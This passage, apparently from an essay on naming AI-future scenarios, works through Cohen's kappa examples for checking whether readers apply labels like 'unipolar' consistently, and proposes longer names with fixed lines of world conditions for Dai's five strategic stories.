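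Giving each scenario its own probability doesn't fully solve the problem, because readers who see one chance split into several small ones tend to judge the event less likely. This is called the "Unlikelihood Effect". In an experiment reported in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, most people who saw the separate figures were unaware of the total. An author who wants readers to judge the odds should therefore state the total, use the same wording for everyone, and describe good and bad outcomes in equal detail.

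### Measuring whether readers agree

Before publishing a label such as "unipolar", an author can check whether different people apply it to the same scenarios. Suppose that two readers independently code 20 scenarios as unipolar or multipolar, with these results:

| | Reader B: unipolar | Reader B: multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: unipolar | 8 | 2 |
| Reader A: multipolar | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But they would have agreed on some scenarios even if they had guessed. Each calls half of the scenarios unipolar, so by chance both would say "unipolar" a quarter of the time and both would say "multipolar" another quarter. Expected agreement is therefore

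0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 0 means the readers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. A kappa of 0.6 means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. That may be good enough for a label in casual discussion, but not for counting how many published scenarios are unipolar, because the two readers disagree about one scenario in five.

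Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If each reader calls 18 of the 20 scenarios multipolar but they choose different pairs as unipolar, they agree on 16 scenarios (80%), all of them multipolar. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11. An author should therefore test a label on a set that contains plenty of both kinds of scenario.

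Twenty scenarios also give only a rough estimate. For the first pair of readers, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.95. With 100 scenarios and the same rate of agreement, it would run from about 0.44 to 0.76.

If a label scores low, the disagreements usually show what to repair:

1. Ask both readers to explain each scenario on which they disagreed.
2. Look for a shared cause. One reader may have counted companies and the other countries, or they may have disagreed about how far behind a rival can be.
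3. Write a rule that settles those cases, such as "unipolar means that no other company is within six months of the leader".
4. Test the new rule on 20 different scenarios, preferably with new readers, since the original pair may remember what they discussed.

If the new readers agree on 19 scenarios and one reader labels half of the scenarios unipolar, kappa rises to 0.9. If kappa hardly changes, the label probably combines two variables, and the author should split it, for example into "unipolar by company" and "unipolar by country".

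Sometimes the label is clear but the scenario leaves out the fact needed to apply it, so readers need an "unspecified" option. If each reader uses the three answers for eight, eight and four scenarios, chance agreement falls to 0.36, and agreement on 16 of the 20 gives a kappa of about 0.69. The readers agree as often as before, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the label has improved.

Agreement also doesn't show that readers are right. Two people could both wrongly assume that a Sovereign Singleton requires a fast takeoff, and their kappa would be perfect. To test the name itself, an author can show it to people without the description, ask about each world condition with "can't tell" as an option, and compare their answers with the intended ones. A name that 12 of 20 people get right and eight get wrong may be worse than one for which ten are right and ten can't tell, because people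 who can't tell know that they have to ask.

Even a small test is worthwhile. If 30% of readers would misunderstand a name, the chance that five readers all understand it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten readers, the chance is less than 3%.

### The five stories with a fixed line

The suggested names below put the system type first, for readers who can choose it or fund research on it. A short name can't contain every condition, so a line beside each name lists the same four world conditions in the same order.

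| Dai's name | Suggested name | Fixed line |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Singleton | Sovereign AI with a decisive lead | Takeoff: unspecified. Actors: one. Access: narrow. Coordination: unspecified. |
| Pivotal Tool | Task AI with a decisive lead | Takeoff: unspecified. Actors: one. Access: narrow. Coordination: unspecified. |
| Research Assistant | Research AI with a small lead | Takeoff: years. Actors: several. Access: narrow. Coordination: unspecified. |
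| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Limited AI under a treaty | Takeoff: years. Actors: unspecified. Access: narrow. Coordination: strong. |
| Corrigible Contender | Competing corrigible AIs | Takeoff: years. Actors: several. Access: wide. Coordination: unspecified. |

"Actors" means the companies or states near the frontier at the crucial moment. "Unspecified" means the story can end well whichever value the condition has, which an author can check with the flip test. An author who hasn't checked should write "unchecked" instead, because readers will otherwise assume the story was found to end well either way.

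The first two lines are identical, so those names have to include the system type. If the Pivotal Tool were an oracle, its name would be "Oracle with a decisive lead". For Shah's version of the Improver, the entries for access and coordination would change to "unspecified", so the name could no longer mention a treaty.

One-word entries leave out timing, such as how long access has to stay narrow or how long takeoff has to stay slow. "Limited AI under a treaty" also drops the word "interim", so readers may think the limits are permanent. The new names need testing on readers as much as the old ones did.

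Dai's five names contain 11 words in total, if "Quality-of-Life" counts as one. The new names contain 26. Each line adds eight, which brings the total to 66, or six times the original length. In a long document, most of the extra length comes from repeating the name, as the Pivotal Tool shows:

| What the author writes | Words over 20 mentions |
|---|---|
| "Pivotal Tool" | 40 |
| "Pivotal Tool", with the line at the first mention | 48 |
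| "Task AI with a decisive lead" | 120 |
| "Task AI with a decisive lead", with the line at the first mention | 128 |

In a long report, the old name therefore works well with the line at its first mention. The longer name is worth the extra words on a slide or in a headline, where people are likely to repeat the name without the line.
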